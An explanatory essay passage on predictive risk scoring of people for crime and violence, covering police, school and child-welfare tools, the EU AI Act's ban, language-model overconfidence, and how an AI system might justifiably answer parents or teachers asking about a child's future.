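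Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are those who profit from them. He wants the law to require companies to report violent threats. If the plaintiffs are right that the problem was executives worrying about their company's image, this would take the decision away from those executives. But a company that is penalized for each missed attacker and not for false alarms will report far more people, so the law would also need to set a standard of evidence.

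### Scores used by police, schools and child-welfare agencies

Governments have been scoring people for much longer than chatbot companies have, mostly from administrative records. In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about a British project originally called the "homicide prediction project". The Ministry of Justice was studying whether official data, including police records on 100,000 to 500,000 people, could help identify those most likely to kill. The ministry said the work was for research only and used data on people with at least one conviction. Statewatch said the documents also covered victims and sensitive information such as self-harm and mental health.

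The two accounts conflict on whose data the project used, but in either case the outcome it tried to predict is rare. Suppose that 100 of 500,000 people in such a dataset would kill someone within two years, and that a model did as well as the random forests in Philadelphia, which found 43% of future homicide suspects and wrongly flagged about 6% of everyone else. The model would flag 43 future killers and about 29,700 other people, so about one in 700 of the people it flagged would go on to kill someone.

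Child-welfare tools usually score a family, and the outcome they predict is often an agency's decision. In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool that helps staff choose which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. It estimates the chance that the authorities will place the child in foster care within two years. This is useful for planning an agency's work, but foster placement is only an indirect measure of whether a parent will harm the child, just as an arrest is only an indirect measure of crime. If officials have removed children from poor families too readily in the past, the tool will predict more removals from such families.

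Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found in 2022 that Allegheny County would have investigated about two-thirds of the Black children reported to it, and about half of the other children, if it had relied on the tool's scores alone. Staff disagreed with about a third of the scores, and their decisions reduced the gap. Human review can therefore correct some of a tool's errors if staff feel free to overrule it.

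The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, made predictions closest to those that most of the cohort studies examine. It combined school grades, attendance and records of abuse with its own files to list pupils who might become criminals. The *Tampa Bay Times* reported in 2020 that 420 children were on the list and that their parents had not been told. In 2024, the office settled a lawsuit over a related programme, in which deputies repeatedly visited people it had identified as likely offenders. It admitted that it had violated their constitutional rights. Many of the facts used to list pupils were signs that a child needed help, and a false alarm was much more harmful when those facts went to the police than it would have been if they had gone to a school counsellor.

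Schools also buy software that looks for present danger. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Gaggle, a program that scans pupils' work and messages, raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. Staff judged almost two-thirds of them no cause for concern. About a third were therefore worth attention, compared with one in 1,000 in the chatbot example, largely because Gaggle also looks for common problems such as bullying and self-harm. This higher rate is not evidence that Gaggle could pick out a future school attacker.

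### The European ban

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely" on profiling or on their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling here means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. Examples of such data in the Act's preamble include nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car. The preamble also says that people should be judged on their actual behaviour.

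The ban does not cover systems that help people assess whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, police may use AI to search the messages of a man found with a bomb, but not to rank a town's residents by how likely they are to build one, based on their personalities.

The ban covers only AI systems that rely "solely" on profiling or personality traits. A system that labelled ten-year-olds as future offenders from personality scores alone would appear to fall clearly under it. If the developers added police contacts or previous offences, they could argue that the system no longer relied only on profiling. The Act classes many of the remaining police systems that assess the risk of offending as "high-risk", which brings duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight that take effect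 later than the ban.

The ban covers only AI systems, so it does not stop a teacher from making the same forecast about a child unaided or with a paper checklist. It also does not apply to the Ministry of Justice's project, because Britain is no longer in the EU.

### Overconfidence about individuals

A language model can give a percentage risk of violence or crime for almost anyone, whether or not researchers have checked its figures against real outcomes. To test its calibration, researchers need to compare its estimates with known outcomes for many people.

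In *Evaluating Language Models as Risk Scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) gave 17 language models descriptions of people from American census data and asked about facts such as whether each person had a high income. The models were fairly good at separating people with a given trait from people without it, but the probabilities they gave were often wrong. Models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, tended to be overconfident, while models without that training treated outcomes as more uncertain than they were.

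The models in that test are now old, and none of the questions concerned violence. Newer models may be better calibrated, and developers can correct a consistently overconfident model by comparing its forecasts with what happened. But for forecasts about seven-year-olds, they would have to wait some twenty years for the outcomes, or use an old cohort whose published results may have been in the model's training data. GPT-5's success with parole transcripts doesn't show that its risk estimates for children would be accurate, because the people in the transcripts were adults, and a model can rank people well while overestimating everyone's risk.

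Overconfidence can greatly increase a model's error. Suppose that 30 of 100 similar boys will become violent. A model that estimates each boy's risk at 30% has an average squared error of 0.21. If it estimates 80% instead, the error is 0.46, which is worse than estimating 50% for every boy (0.25) or even 0% (0.30). Yet the parent of any one boy could not tell from the answer that 80% was wrong, and the model's explanation might be sensible.

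A chatbot also usually gets its information from only one adult. In Quebec, aggression that worried both mothers and teachers was a much stronger warning sign than aggression that worried only mothers. A mother may describe her child's aggression just as vividly in either case. If the chatbot answers without asking what the teachers think, it ignores one of the most useful facts available.

### What a justified answer about a child looks like

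Suppose a mother writes that her seven-year-old son hits other children and steals, and asks an AI system whether he will become a criminal. A justified answer would say that most children like him do not, and give figures for a specific outcome by a specific age. In the Quebec cohort, between about 15% and 43% of children with high aggression ratings faced a criminal charge of any kind by 25, depending on how long the aggression lasted and who reported it, compared with 7% of children with low aggression. The answer should add that the chance of a violent offence is lower, that boys' rates are higher than girls', and that these children grew up in one Canadian province decades ago.

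The range is wide because the mother has given few facts, and the system should tell her which other facts would change the estimate. The estimate would rise if his teachers described the same behaviour and it continued for several years, and fall if the behaviour occurred only at home or faded by the time he was ten or eleven. The family can get help before these facts are known.

An AI system can be overconfident in either direction when it answers a question about a boy with early behaviour problems. If it says he shows the signs of a future offender, it treats offending as part of his character, though most such boys don't become offenders. Saying he will grow out of it is more often right, but could persuade a worried parent to turn down support that works best at his age.

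A teacher might instead paste in notes on a class of 25 and ask which pupil will become violent. The system should decline to name one. In the earlier example of a screen with an AUC of 0.75, 62% of the 50 highest-scoring children out of 1,000 never had the outcome, even though one child in ten did. The most worrying pupil in this class would probably not become violent either, and the pupil's name could stay in a school file long after the teacher's reasons for asking no longer apply. If the school has only one place in a support programme, the system can help her compare what the children need this term, which she can observe and check.

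An official deciding whether to remove a child from a school or a family needs to be even more cautious. Nobody has tested a chatbot's percentage on similar children in that district, even though it looks like the output of a risk instrument. The chatbot can explain what published studies found, identify facts missing from the file and point out where a report presents an allegation as a finding, but it should not supply a score for the official to copy into the decision.

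If, however, the teacher writes that a pupil has brought a knife to school and named the classmate he means to stab, the system should tell her to call the police at once and follow the school's emergency plan. A base rate for seven-year-olds would not help her, and the system can give this advice without predicting what the boy will be like as an adult.
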